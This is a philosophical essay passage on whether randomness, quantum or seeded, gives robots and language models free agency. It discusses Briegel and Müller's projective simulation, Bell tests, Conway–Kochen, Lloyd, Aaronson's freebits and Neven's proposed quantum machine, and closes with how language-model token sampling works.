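The neurobiologist Brembs welcomed Briegel's paper as a proof of principle that free will could exist in physical objects, including nonliving ones, in *Flashback* (Brembs, 2013), a blog post first published in 2011. He quotes Briegel as saying that people could in principle build free robots even if human freedom were an illusion, and that present-day technology would be enough.

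His later work with Müller claims less. In their 2015 paper, they defended attributable agency, which they called a necessary precondition of free will, but said they had not explained human free will "in all of its complexity and moral significance". In *Stochastic libertarianism* (2016), they presented the model as a new libertarian theory of free agency and answered the worry that undetermined acts would destroy an agent's integrity. By 2018 they thought the word "libertarianism" combined too many separate claims. They argued only that free agency is compatible with indeterminism, and took no position on whether it is also compatible with determinism.

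They use "free agency" to mean something between mere movement and free will. If someone on a bus steps on your foot because another passenger pushed him, that is mere movement. If he does it to hurt you, you can blame him morally. If he does it absent-mindedly, he didn't intend it but could have avoided it, which is the middle case they are interested in. Cats can act freely in this sense too. You might brush a cat to stop her shedding hair on the carpet, but you would try to teach her not to sit on the keyboard.

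Müller and Briegel require a free agent to make a causal difference, be capable of more than fixed reflexes, and be flexible and able to learn. A thermostat fails because its response is fixed, and a lottery machine because its results are merely erratic. The agent's behaviour must also make sense *for the agent*. For animals, they explain this in terms of the animal's needs and what is good for it. They admit they have not fully worked out what this means for artificial agents, but they think it is enough if an agent acts on its own considerations and develops them in a meaningful way.

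This last condition is the difficult one for a machine. A guard robot with two arrows and two moves needs only four weights, yet it affects what happens, varies its behaviour and learns. Whether it acts on considerations depends on how we interpret its clips. Müller and Briegel acknowledge that reading clips as considerations is an interpretation they have adopted, and a programmer could rename "warm desk" as "clip 17" without changing the walk. Warmth matters to a real cat whatever anyone calls it, but only the reward, which comes from outside, makes one of the robot's moves better than another.

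A newer version of the model needs less guidance of this kind. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a timed response task and on navigating a grid they could only partly observe. The agents used only the accuracy of their own predictions to learn to distinguish situations that looked alike. They could then work out the best way to reach any target observation, but this ability doesn't give them a reason to prefer one target over another.

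### Is quantum indeterminism a key resource?

In their 2025 book *Projective Simulation in Action*, Briegel and Müller connect the model with quantum mechanics and the philosophy of agency, and describe quantum indeterminism as "a key resource" for projective simulation and for agency in general. The 2018 paper helps explain what they mean by a resource. Müller and Briegel start with a random process, as physicists do when they explain the jittering of pollen grains in water, and build the agent out of it. Most theories of free will that involve chance instead start with an agent that could be deterministic, and then look for a place where some randomness would be harmless or useful.

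Quantum physics can also change the walk itself. In an ordinary walk, the probabilities of different routes to the same clip add up. In the quantum walk that Briegel and De las Cuevas describe, each route has an amplitude, a number that can be negative, and the probability of reaching the clip is the square of the amplitudes' sum. Suppose two routes lead to "go to Ana", and each would have a probability of 1/4 on its own. An ordinary walk reaches that clip with probability 1/2. In a quantum walk, the amplitudes could both be 1/2, giving a probability of 1, or they could be 1/2 and −1/2, giving 0.

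Müller and Briegel say that such effects can speed up the agent's deliberation and learning. That would be a good reason to build a quantum robot, but it doesn't show that the robot would have more control over its choices, because it could reach the same decision sooner without having any more control over it.

The book also draws on QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that treats quantum probabilities as an agent's expectations about the results of its own actions. This gives agents an important place in physics. But using agents to interpret quantum mechanics, and quantum mechanics to explain how agents can exist, risks circular reasoning.

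*Can a quantum system have agency?* (Schmidtke, 2025) reports that Briegel and Müller see quantum indeterminism as key to genuine agency, and that they ask in their book whether artificial systems such as AI agents could act under certain conditions. The article is an announcement from Müller's university, not an independent review. According to the book's more cautious abstract, a coherent notion of agency is possible within a modern scientific view of the world, but this doesn't necessarily settle what human agency is based on.

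The 2018 paper aimed to show that agency and indeterminism are compatible, and a working model can do that. To show that indeterminism is *key*, Briegel and Müller would also need to show that an agent loses something without it. The obvious comparison is a robot with the same clips, weights and learning rule, but with its walk determined by a seeded, deterministic number generator. They concede that this robot would behave much the same in most situations.

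## Does it matter whether the randomness is quantum?

Suppose an engineer replaces the care robot's beam splitter with a good seeded generator. The robot keeps its records, weights and rules, so it visits Ana and Ben with the same odds as before. If the robot chose freely before, it is hard to believe that the replacement took that freedom away.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) applies this substitution argument to a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atomic nuclei. He thinks anyone who calls this robot free should still call it free after a pseudo-random simulation replaces the nuclei.

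Dennett reaches a similar conclusion in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) with the example of two chess programs that play each other many times on a deterministic computer. A pseudo-random generator varies the games. Suppose one program loses a game in which castling would have saved it. Dennett thinks we should judge whether it could have castled by looking at what it does in similar positions, not by replaying the same game from the same seed. If it often castles in similar positions, it was able to castle in this one, and truly random numbers would not have made it any more able.

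Briegel and Müller concede that a seeded version of their agent would behave similarly "in most situations", but they mention encryption systems that failed because they relied on pseudo-random numbers. In matching pennies, an opponent who learned the seed would win every round, whereas on the standard reading of quantum mechanics nobody can learn a photon's path in advance. Using photons would therefore protect a player better, but it wouldn't give the player any more control over which side of the coin comes up. The care robot has no opponent, so it doesn't need this protection. Briegel and Müller also hold that a seed would add nothing to our understanding of the agent, because its clips and weights already account for how it develops. That seems right, but it applies equally to photons.

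### Alternatives that leave no trace

A libertarian can accept all this and still say that the engineer took something away. On an evening when the robot goes to Ana, it behaves the same whether or not Ben has locked his door, but it could have gone in to Ben only if the door was unlocked. Likewise, whether the future was open is a fact about the world that may make no difference to what the robot does.

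This reply limits what the substitution argument can prove. The swap does not change the robot's control, but it may remove the robot's alternative possibilities. Even so, the robot with the photon has an advantage only if its future really was open, which is partly a question for physics.

### What a Bell test can certify

No one can answer the question from a list of the robot's visits, because a good seeded generator produces the same kind of list. But in the 1960s, the physicist John Bell found that measurements on pairs of particles can rule out some kinds of hidden plan.

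His idea can be explained with a game. Suppose Ana and Ben sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each gets a question, 0 or 1, from a separate coin toss, and each must answer 0 or 1. If both questions are 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer. They can agree beforehand on how each of them will answer each question. To win in all three cases where their answers must match, they have to give the same answer to every question, and then they lose when both questions are 1. So no plan wins more than 75 per cent of the time on average, and choosing among plans at random doesn't help.

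Ana and Ben can do better if they share two entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated. Each measures one particle in a way that depends on the question and answers with the result. The best quantum strategy wins about 85 per cent of the time. If two devices keep winning more than 75 per cent of their games without communicating, their answers cannot all have been fixed before the questions arrived. Physicists call this experiment a Bell test, and it works even if they don't know what is inside the devices.

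*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public service that produces random numbers this way. A laser creates pairs of entangled photons, which travel to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are in flight, a hardware generator at each station picks one of two measurement settings, which serves as the question. Light takes about 0.37 millionths of a second to travel between the stations, and each station records its result before light could carry the other's setting to it.

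The service runs 15 million trials in about 60 seconds. The raw results are far from evenly balanced, so computers first check that they are unpredictable enough. The best possible guess at the whole record must have at most a 1 in 2⁸²⁰ chance of being right. The computers then use a random seed from an independent service to condense the results into 512 nearly perfect random bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. If the care robot used 16 bits for each draw, one successful attempt would supply it for 32 evenings.

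Bell tests can also yield more randomness than they use. The review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) describes photon experiments that produced hundreds of millions more certified random bits than they used.

A related technique, randomness amplification, makes imperfect randomness much closer to perfect. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) explains that Bell tests seem circular, because they need random settings to certify random results. Amplification, which is impossible in classical physics, lets experimenters start from a weak source. They still need some randomness to begin with, so no Bell test can prove that chance exists to someone who assumes it doesn't.

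The certificate also depends on four other assumptions, which Kavuri and colleagues list: no signal travels faster than light, the settings are independent of the devices, the clocks and distances are accurate, and the recording equipment is secure. The care robot's own photon has no certificate, because one photon at one mirror is not a Bell test, so the engineer has to trust the manufacturer's account of the lamp. He could instead load the robot with certified numbers from a laboratory, but they would already be in its memory when Ana and Ben pressed their buttons, and they would determine the visit just as a seed does.

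### Free settings without a free chooser

Physicists call the assumption about the settings "free choice", but Bell tests do not depend on human free will. One definition counts a setting as free if it is correlated only with things it could have caused. The setting must then be statistically independent of what happened before, but nobody has to intend it. In Kavuri and colleagues' experiment, no human chose the settings.

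Walleczek (2016), in *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics*, argues that Bell required even less of free settings than many physicists suppose. In 1976 Bell described free settings as ones that the shared past does not determine. A year later he admitted that this was a mistake, since his theorem did not follow from that definition. He needed the settings to carry no information about the particles' hidden state. He thought that chaos or pseudo-randomness in a computer could provide settings "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand". So the care robot's seeded generator could supply the "free choices" in a Bell test, even though its seed had fixed every one.

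Walleczek distinguishes an agent, which is a source of control, from a mere source of random variables, such as a random number generator, which lacks control. Physicists can use either to pick the settings in a Bell test, so a successful test doesn't show whether the people running it have free will.

### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published their "free will theorem" in 2006 and a stronger version in 2009. The theorem concerns two entangled spin-1 particles. One experimenter chooses three directions at right angles to each other and measures the square of one particle's spin along each, which is always 0 or 1. A second experimenter, far away, measures the other particle along a single direction.

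The stronger version makes three assumptions. First, the three measurements on a particle always give two 1s and one 0. Second, if both experimenters measure along the same direction, they get the same result. Third, if the experimenters are too far apart for light to pass between them in time, each can choose directions freely, and neither choice affects the other particle's response. It follows that if the experimenters' choices are not a function of the past, the particles' responses aren't either.

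To see why, suppose the past did determine the responses. Since the distant choice makes no difference and the particles always agree, the past would have to fix a 0 or 1 for each direction. But mathematicians have found a set of 33 directions for which no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies the first assumption.

Conway and Kochen concluded from their free will theorem that if people have free will, particles must have a "small share of this valuable commodity" too. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, calls this whimsical and takes the theorem to be about the conflict between deterministic models of quantum mechanics and special relativity. Aaronson would rename it the "freshly-generated randomness theorem" and points out that dice-throwing machines could replace the experimenters.

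In the theorem, "free" means only that the past does not determine the outcome. A particle could be free in this sense without having preferences or any way to act on them. At most, the theorem shows that particles meet the first of Calude and colleagues' conditions for freedom, which is having more than one possible outcome. Walleczek also considers it circular to use the theorem to argue for free will, because it assumes that the experimenters' choices are undetermined in order to conclude that the particles' responses are undetermined.

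### Does quantum mechanics leave the future open?

Bohmian mechanics is a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have exact positions and a wave guides them. It is deterministic, so a particle's starting position settles which way it leaves a beam splitter. It makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. It agrees with Bell tests because it allows the setting at one station to affect the distant particle instantly, though nobody can use the effect to send a message. If Bohmian mechanics is true, the robot's beam splitter is a seeded generator whose seed nobody can read.

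On the many-worlds view, both detectors click, and the world divides into branches that no longer affect each other in practice. The robot goes to Ana in one branch and to Ben in another. The equations for the whole process are deterministic, so if God replayed the evening 1,000 times, every replay would contain both visits. Libertarians usually think of an open future as one in which either visit could happen but only one will, and the many-worlds view doesn't provide that.

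Another way to keep determinism is to deny that the settings of the measuring devices are independent of the particles, a view known as superdeterminism. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft defends a theory of this kind. Bell did not expect to see a serious version of it. Aaronson compares it to the belief that God planted fossils to confuse palaeontologists, because the particles, the measuring devices and the experimenters' brains would all have to be correlated in just the right way.

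Aaronson considers physical indeterminism about as well established as evolution. He doesn't count Bohmian mechanics against this, because its determinism makes no difference to what anyone can predict, and he thinks such determinism is too feeble to threaten free will. By the same reasoning, an open future that makes no difference to any prediction seems too feeble to create free will. A libertarian who relies on the robot's photon has to say that the robot's freedom depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, even though no experiment can distinguish the standard one from Bohm's.

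### When even the odds are unknown

Aaronson thinks a stronger kind of unpredictability could matter. He sets aside the "will" part of free will, which he considers outside the scope of science, and focuses on the "free" part. Roughly, a system is free in his sense if no outside observer, using any technology that physics allows, could work out even the probabilities of what it will do without destroying the system. This kind of unpredictability is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Neven and colleagues also appeal to it in their case for quantum robots.

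Aaronson illustrates the idea with two predictions. Almost everyone would give the same probability that the last digit of the Dow Jones average three weeks from now will be even, but there is no agreed way to assign a probability to humans making contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation in the next 500 years.

The care robot's photon is like the digit, because everyone who knows the mirror agrees that the probability is 0.7. Hiding the number wouldn't help, since an observer could examine the lamp and the mirror without disturbing them and calculate the odds. Aaronson therefore looks for quantum states, which he calls freebits, that no such device produced and whose history goes back to the beginning of the universe. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, so even a perfect instrument could not learn everything about a freebit. If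 brains amplify freebits, nobody could calculate the odds of some human decisions.

Aaronson doesn't claim that this happens, and says he is sceptical. Radiation left over from the early universe might carry freebits, but it set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and someone would have to explain how they survived until then. It would also be strange if people lost their freedom at the bottom of a deep mine, where this radiation can't reach them. He offers the idea partly because science could refute it, by showing that brains are as predictable, in terms of probabilities, as computers with random number generators.

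Aaronson cares about prediction largely because of copying. He sees no practical test that would distinguish a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of that person. An engineer can copy a care robot's software into 100 other robots, or restore it from a backup after an accident. If people could be copied this way, a traveller could send a copy to Mars and would then have to ask what should happen to the original on Earth. He adds that even a program that passed for human in conversation would look "crude and automaton-like" to anyone who could read, trace and copy its code. He would still treat deleting the last copy of an emulated human brain as murder, because it would destroy something irreplaceable.

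In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, a deterministic program that converses as well as a human sometimes breaks ties using data from sensors that track a gerbil in a box. If nobody can assign odds to the gerbil's movements, the program and the gerbil together seem to be free in Aaronson's sense, and unplugging the box would make the program unfree. He replies that the gerbil is part of the program's surroundings, because anyone can disconnect it and leave the program as it was. In a brain, by contrast, it may be impossible to separate the source of the noise from the thinking.

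By this standard, the care robot's beam splitter is, like the gerbil, a replaceable source of randomness. Briegel and Müller regard the random walk as part of the agent, but their random source seems replaceable too, since an engineer could swap it and leave every clip and weight in place. To avoid this problem, a machine might have to store its memories in the same delicate quantum states that make it unpredictable. Even then, Aaronson would say only that the machine met a condition that freedom may require, not that it was free. Even if the noise couldn't be separated from the machine, it might have nothing to do with the machine's goals.

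### A machine that cannot predict itself

Lloyd thinks quantum chance adds randomness to a decision but not freedom. He argues that our sense of freedom comes from computation, because a machine that decides by following rules can't always predict its decision before making it, whether or not determinism is true.

He adapts Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a forecaster could take a description of any robot and correctly predict whether it will go to Ana or to Ben. An engineer installs the forecaster in a robot and programs the robot to run it on the robot's own description, then go to whichever person the forecaster didn't name. The forecaster either gets this robot wrong or never gives an answer, so no forecaster can be right about every robot.

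Lloyd's second argument concerns robots that, like real ones, must decide by a deadline. If every robot must decide within a certain number of steps, a forecaster can predict a robot's decision by running its program and waiting. But a forecaster that works for every robot must sometimes take longer than the robot does. If it always finished within the step limit, the contrary robot would have time to consult it and do the opposite.

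Both arguments apply equally to machines that are deterministic, use random numbers or exploit quantum effects, so replacing the robot's photon with a seed doesn't affect either argument.

Lloyd uses these results to explain why people feel free, but he doesn't claim to prove that they are. He proposes a test in which a decider asks itself whether it makes decisions, whether it reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anything that honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself, and the care robot would fail for the same reason. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system meets all the criteria.

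The proofs show that some decisions are unpredictable, not that most are. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the chiles rellenos.

Aaronson objects that, despite Lloyd's argument, an agent with slightly more computing power than another could still predict it. An engineer could run a copy of the seeded robot's program on a faster computer, seal the result in an envelope so that the robot couldn't see and defy it, and let Ana open it after the visit. If the robot used a photon, the engineer could predict only a 0.7 probability that it would choose Ana, but for Aaronson that prediction would be enough to show that the robot was not free.

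## Could a quantum machine act on its own preferences?

The care robot's wants set the odds at its mirror but don't affect which detector clicks. In 2021 Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's Quantum AI laboratory, and his colleagues proposed a machine whose preferences might affect the outcome. They agree that a die gives nobody agency, as their example of the child and the ice cream showed. But they think preferences could be at work inside events that physicists describe as random, and that a large enough quantum computer would allow this.

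### From pleasant feelings to forces

Eating fruit and sleeping well feel good and keep people healthy, while getting too close to a fire hurts and damages the body. Neven and colleagues argue that natural selection alone does not explain this match between what feels good and what is good for the body, because it acts on what animals do, not on how they feel. An animal that felt bliss while fleeing a fire would survive just as well. The match makes sense, they say, if animals can choose to do what feels good, because evolution would then favour those that enjoyed useful behaviour.

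This is a reason to think that feelings affect behaviour, but not that anything undetermined is involved. Suppose pain is a state of the brain that makes an animal pull away. Animals with pain and pleasure swapped would then walk into fires, and natural selection would remove them even in a deterministic world. Neven and his co-authors say that how actions feel would be irrelevant if laws or chance settled everything, but this overlooks the possibility that the laws also describe feelings.

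Next they propose that a force is what a preference looks like from outside. A system with a strong, consistent preference does the same thing every time, so physicists describe it with deterministic equations, but they need probabilities when the preference is weak or inconsistent. The proposal covers all matter, so a photon that goes through the robot's mirror seven times in ten could have a mild preference for going through. But nothing in the theory makes the photon's preference agree with the robot's preference for Ana, which comes from her falls.

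If preferences had effects that known forces don't, physicists might expect to notice. Neven and colleagues answer that such cases stay hidden because scientists revise their laws to explain them. When the arms of spiral galaxies didn't move as expected, for example, physicists postulated dark matter rather than concluding that galaxies prefer their shapes. Neven and colleagues therefore turn to systems whose behaviour nobody can check against a prediction.

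Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, until a measurement gives one or the other. In a 2019 experiment, Google's team set every qubit to 0, applied a random sequence of operations and measured the result, a string of 0s and 1s. For 100 qubits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible strings. A computer listing a billion of their probabilities per second would take about 40 trillion years to list them all. Neven and his co-authors say that with about 100 qubits and 1,000 operations, no computer of any kind could calculate these probabilities, so nobody could rule out that a preference had helped select the string.

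### A machine with a happy state

The machine that Neven and colleagues sketch has three parts. The first is a quantum circuit that looks for a state it "likes". Engineers run the circuit, read the output string, and adjust the settings to make that string slightly more likely next time. After perhaps a million rounds, the circuit favours a limited set of strings, a result the researchers call the happy state.

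The second part protects this state with quantum error correction. In a simplified version, three bits store a 0 as 000 or a 1 as 111. A controller checks whether the first two bits match and whether the last two match. If both checks fail, the middle bit has probably flipped, and the controller flips it back. The checks give the same results for 000 and 111, so the controller can repair an error without measuring the stored value. In a quantum computer, this keeps the repair from destroying the superposition. The engineers would also match the results of the checks to English words for feelings, so the machine would report unease if errors increased because the laboratory's air conditioning had failed.

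The third part is a neural network that learns a task such as classifying images. Wrong answers push the machine away from its happy state, and the network receives information about that state as an extra input. Neven and his co-authors conjecture that a machine would learn better if its stability depended on its answers.

They designed the machine but left building it as a future project. Quantum processors, neural networks and methods for mapping words by meaning all exist separately. They also suggested a useful test, which is to compare how well the network learns when the second part protects the happy state with how well it learns when that part protects an arbitrary quantum or classical state.

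The search for a happy state is seriously flawed because it would find one even in a machine with no preferences. Whichever strings came up early would become more likely, just as identical robots developed different habits when a nurse rewarded every visit. Neven and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could attribute the selection to statistical fluctuation. They reply that nobody could demonstrate this, but that would also leave no way to demonstrate a preference.

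The machine's reports of feelings are weak evidence that it has any. Engineers could reverse the list of words, and the machine would report delight when the air conditioning failed. Neven and his co-authors use a similar argument against the idea that present AI systems feel joy: reversing the sign of their rewards would make no important physical difference. They could answer that stable and unstable states differ whatever words go with them. That is true, but a marble at the bottom of a bowl is also in a stable state, so stability alone doesn't show that a machine feels anything.

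### Six hundred runs in a thousand

Suppose the robot prefers to visit Ana before Ben, but it has a quantum chip that gives each of them equal odds of being first. The robot's preference either changes how often Ana comes first or it doesn't.

If the robot gets its way 60 per cent of the time, it will visit Ana about 600 times in 1,000 runs, instead of the 500 that quantum theory predicts. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 15.8, so the difference is more than six standard deviations. Chance would produce at least 600 visits in fewer than one in a billion sets of 1,000 runs. A weaker preference takes more runs to detect. If the robot gets its way 51 per cent of the time, a gap of six standard deviations takes about 90,000 runs.

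If Ana still gets about 500 visits, the preference has not changed how often the robot does what it prefers. The preference could still have changed the order of the visits, but the engineer's log would again show any order that depended on Ben's pain.

Neven and colleagues are willing to depart from present physics by suggesting that an undiscovered force might act on many qubits at once. They expect physicists to add any such force to their equations. They could also say that the preference is neither an addition to the 50:50 odds nor without effect, because the odds are how the preference looks from outside. But this only renames the odds. It also removes any advantage of the quantum machine, since the forces in a seeded robot's circuits would express preferences too.

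### Strings that never repeat

They also reply that large systems produce too many different outcomes to count. If a 100-qubit machine produced a million strings, all equally likely, the chance that any string came up twice would be less than one in a billion billion, so nobody could discover that a particular string came up too often.

But an experimenter can count features of the strings instead, as Neven and colleagues propose. They would prepare a state in which every string with a certain number of 1s is equally likely, then use machine learning to look for patterns that equal likelihood wouldn't produce. With 100 qubits and exactly fifty 1s, there are about 10²⁹ possible strings, and half of them begin with 1. If a machine preferred those strings and got them 60 per cent of the time, the bias would be detectable in 1,000 runs, even if no string repeated. The researchers call the chance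 of finding agency this way a big "maybe", and warn that faulty hardware would also leave patterns.

A preference would be even easier to detect in the robot, because its software converts every string into a visit to either Ana or Ben. The engineer can test for one without calculating any probabilities, by running the same circuit on evenings when Ben is in pain and evenings when he is well, and comparing how often the robot visits him. Quantum theory predicts that the odds will be the same. A preference for some complicated set of strings could go unnoticed, but if it didn't change how often the robot visited Ana or Ben, it would not help either of them.

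The benchmarks engineers use for quantum processors don't need repeated strings either. A common one averages the probabilities that quantum theory gave to the strings that appeared. Suppose there are four possible strings, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A perfect processor averages 0.365, because it mostly produces the more likely strings, and a processor producing pure noise averages 0.25. If a processor preferred the least likely string and produced it 30 per cent of the time, its average would fall to about 0.28.

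These benchmarks test the statistics only partly. Ordinary noise also lowers the average, and a preference between equally likely strings leaves it unchanged. Calculating the probabilities is practical only for smaller or simpler circuits, so engineers have to extrapolate from those to the largest ones. In theory, a preference could appear only in circuits too large to check. But it would then have to begin just where the calculation becomes impractical, and that starting point would have to move up whenever somebody built a faster computer.

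### Outcomes with odds that nobody can calculate

Neven and colleagues conflate two different situations when they say that the outcomes of large quantum circuits have the Knightian uncertainty that interests Aaronson. In their circuit, every qubit starts at 0 and the engineers choose every operation, so quantum theory gives each output string a definite probability. Nobody can calculate all of these probabilities, just as nobody has worked out the result of a perfectly played game of chess, though the rules already determine it. With Aaronson's freebits, an observer would lack information about the starting state itself.

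Someone with a second processor of the same kind could also run the same circuit and get strings with the same odds, without calculating any of them. Neven and his co-authors admit in a note that nobody can calculate the paths of a large, chaotic collection of ordinary particles either, though quantum systems reach this point with far fewer parts. If being hard to calculate were enough to leave room for agency, there would be room for it in a cloud, which is also a large, chaotic collection of particles.

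Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, set a stricter condition by identifying free will with behaviour that no algorithm can compute, however long it runs. They infer that nobody may be able to simulate the free part of a mind. A quantum processor doesn't meet this condition, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could calculate the probabilities of all its outcomes. Kalai (2022), in *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will*, argues that quantum computers are impossible in principle, and that this makes complex quantum systems in nature, including people's future decisions, impossible to predict. His argument implies that the machine Neven and his co-authors want could never work.

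### Why a purely quantum machine could not deliberate

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a purely quantum machine could make little use of a preference because it can't compare its options. They call a system purely quantum if neither measurement nor contact with its surroundings ever pushes it into definite values such as 0 or 1. They say an agent must be able to model its surroundings, use the model to work out where each action would lead, and reliably take the action with the best outcome.

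To compare visiting Ana with visiting Ben, the care robot runs its model of the evening twice. An ordinary computer can read the same data both times. But if the data are an unknown quantum state, the first run uses them up, and the no-cloning theorem rules out copying them beforehand.

The proof starts with a device that turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum theory is linear, so the device acts separately on each part of a superposition. Given a qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, it produces an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Measuring two real copies would give 00, 01, 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each. But measuring these two qubits never gives 01 or 10, so the device hasn't copied the original.

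Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the surroundings supply as many identical copies as the agent needs. The agent can now model every action, but it still can't reliably carry out the best one. In their example, the agent prefers a qubit to read 0 and can either leave it alone or flip it. The qubit has a 0.75 chance of reading 0, so leaving it alone is better. The agent tries each action on a spare copy and uses the results to control what happens to a third. But those results are superpositions too, so the circuit mixes the two actions, and the chance of getting 0 is only 0.625, lower than if the agent had always left the qubit alone without deliberating.

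Imperfect copies don't solve the problem, because the agent's models become less accurate as it considers more actions. The best device that works equally well on every qubit can turn one qubit into two copies, each with a fidelity of 5/6. A perfect match would have a fidelity of 1, and a random guess averages 1/2. For three copies the fidelity is 7/9, and it falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows.

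If a machine's data are guaranteed in advance to be definite 0s and 1s, the machine can copy them freely and all these difficulties disappear. So the argument doesn't apply to a care robot that keeps its records in ordinary memory and uses a photon only for the draw. It also doesn't rule out the design with the happy state, which measures its qubits and passes the results to a controller. But the designers of such mixed machines still have to explain what the quantum part contributes to a decision if the classical part does the comparing.

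Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no reason in principle to rule out fully quantum agents. Adlam and colleagues respond that that work concerned how such agents could sense things, not how they could decide. A defender of quantum agents could also use a weaker definition of agency. Briegel and Müller's cat doesn't meet the conditions because she doesn't compare her options, but many people would still say that she acts. Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields use weaker notions of agency, and that a single calculation doesn't require copying. They also leave open whether someone could design a better circuit than the ones they tried.

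### Free will as a quantum outcome

In *Hard Problem and Free Will*, D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) argue that consciousness is a quantum system's experience of its own state, and that the experience is private because nobody else can copy the state. They call a will free if an outside observer can't predict it and the reason isn't a lack of knowledge. On this view, the random result of a quantum process is the free will of the conscious system undergoing it.

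This definition rules out free will in any classical computer, because anyone who fails to predict one merely lacks some piece of knowledge, such as the seed. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) makes a similar distinction using Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing, say, £1,000. A predictor has put £1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. According to the paper, an artificial intelligence on a classical computer that believed in its own free will would wrongly think it could outwit the predictor.

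Both tests concern prediction, and a photon's click at the robot's mirror is also unpredictable. D'Ariano and Faggin add that the result is random only for outsiders, while the conscious system knows exactly what it is. But knowing the result doesn't mean the system chose it, just as a passenger may know which way the bus has turned without having steered it. The odds of each result also follow from the system's state and history by the usual quantum rules, so the dilemma about 600 runs in 1,000 applies here too. D'Ariano and Faggin point out that an ordinary computer could simulate about a dozen qubits of such a conscious process. With a seeded random number generator, it could make the same choices equally often, but none of them would be free by their definition.

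Adlam and colleagues also question how the brain could store an experience in memory or use it to deliberate if nobody can copy it. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that the brain repeatedly prepares the same state while a person pays attention, and measures each copy. For a single qubit, the recalled state's fidelity is at most (M + 1)/(M + 2) with M copies, which is 2/3 for one copy and 11/12 for ten. But under the no-cloning theorem, the brain cannot produce those copies from an unknown state. If the brain instead had a recipe for the state, somebody could copy the recipe, and the experience would no longer be private in the way the theory requires.

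### Superpositions and brains

Neven's more recent work is mainly about consciousness. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven, Zalcman and colleagues propose that an experience arises whenever a superposition forms. The 2021 essay followed the physicist Roger Penrose in linking experience to a superposition's collapse into one definite state. The new paper argues that if several entangled qubits all had an experience when one of them collapsed, people could use this to send messages faster than light.

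The paper's most ambitious test would entangle a human brain with a quantum computer and ask the person whether their experience became richer. Neven and colleagues first plan simpler tests with fruit flies and small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, repeating a comparison made in a 2018 study of 80 mice. That study found that two forms of the anaesthetic xenon with nuclear spin, a quantum property, were about 30 per cent less potent than two forms without it. Caltech's *Linking Biological and Synthetic Qubits to Test a Theory of Consciousness* (2025) announced a talk in which Neven would outline the programme. The company Nirvanic hopes to use theories of quantum consciousness to build AI capable of moral reasoning, according to The Quantum Insider's *Is Consciousness Research The Next Big Quantum Use Case?* (2025).

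If the xenon result holds up, it will be evidence that nuclear spin affects anaesthesia, but it won't show that a preference can influence a quantum outcome. The 2024 paper says only that a moment of agency "may coincide" with the formation of a superposition. It also adopts the many-worlds view and holds that a system has a different series of experiences in each branch. That makes it harder to see what a preference could do, since a robot that wants to visit Ana would still go to Ben in another branch.

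## Does a language model choose when it samples its next word?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In principle this calculation involves no chance, so the same text always gets the same scores. A separate program, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random using those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the network calculates new scores.

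The care robot works the same way when its software sets the weights and a random draw determines the visit. But a language model may make thousands of draws in a single answer, and each one changes the network's next input.

### From scores to words

Suppose the care robot consults a language model, which has to complete the line "First visit:". To keep the numbers small, only three tokens are possible. The network gives "Ana" a score of 2, "Ben" a score of 1 and "Nobody" a score of 0. The sampler converts these into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

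p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T).

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Ana's probability is therefore 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Lower temperatures favour the top token more strongly, and higher ones spread the probability out:

| Temperature | Ana | Ben | Nobody |
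|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Numbers from 0 up to Ana's probability produce "Ana", the next range produces "Ben", and the rest produce "Nobody". If the number is 0.85, the model writes "Ana" at a temperature of 0.5, "Ben" at 1 and "Nobody" at 2, although the network's scores are the same each time.

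The random number used in sampling normally comes from a seeded generator. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that several widely used programs for running language models still use a pseudo-random generator called the Mersenne Twister by default. With the same seed and the same scores, the model will write the same text again. So on the strict reading of alternative possibilities, an ordinary chatbot has no more of them than the seeded care robot.

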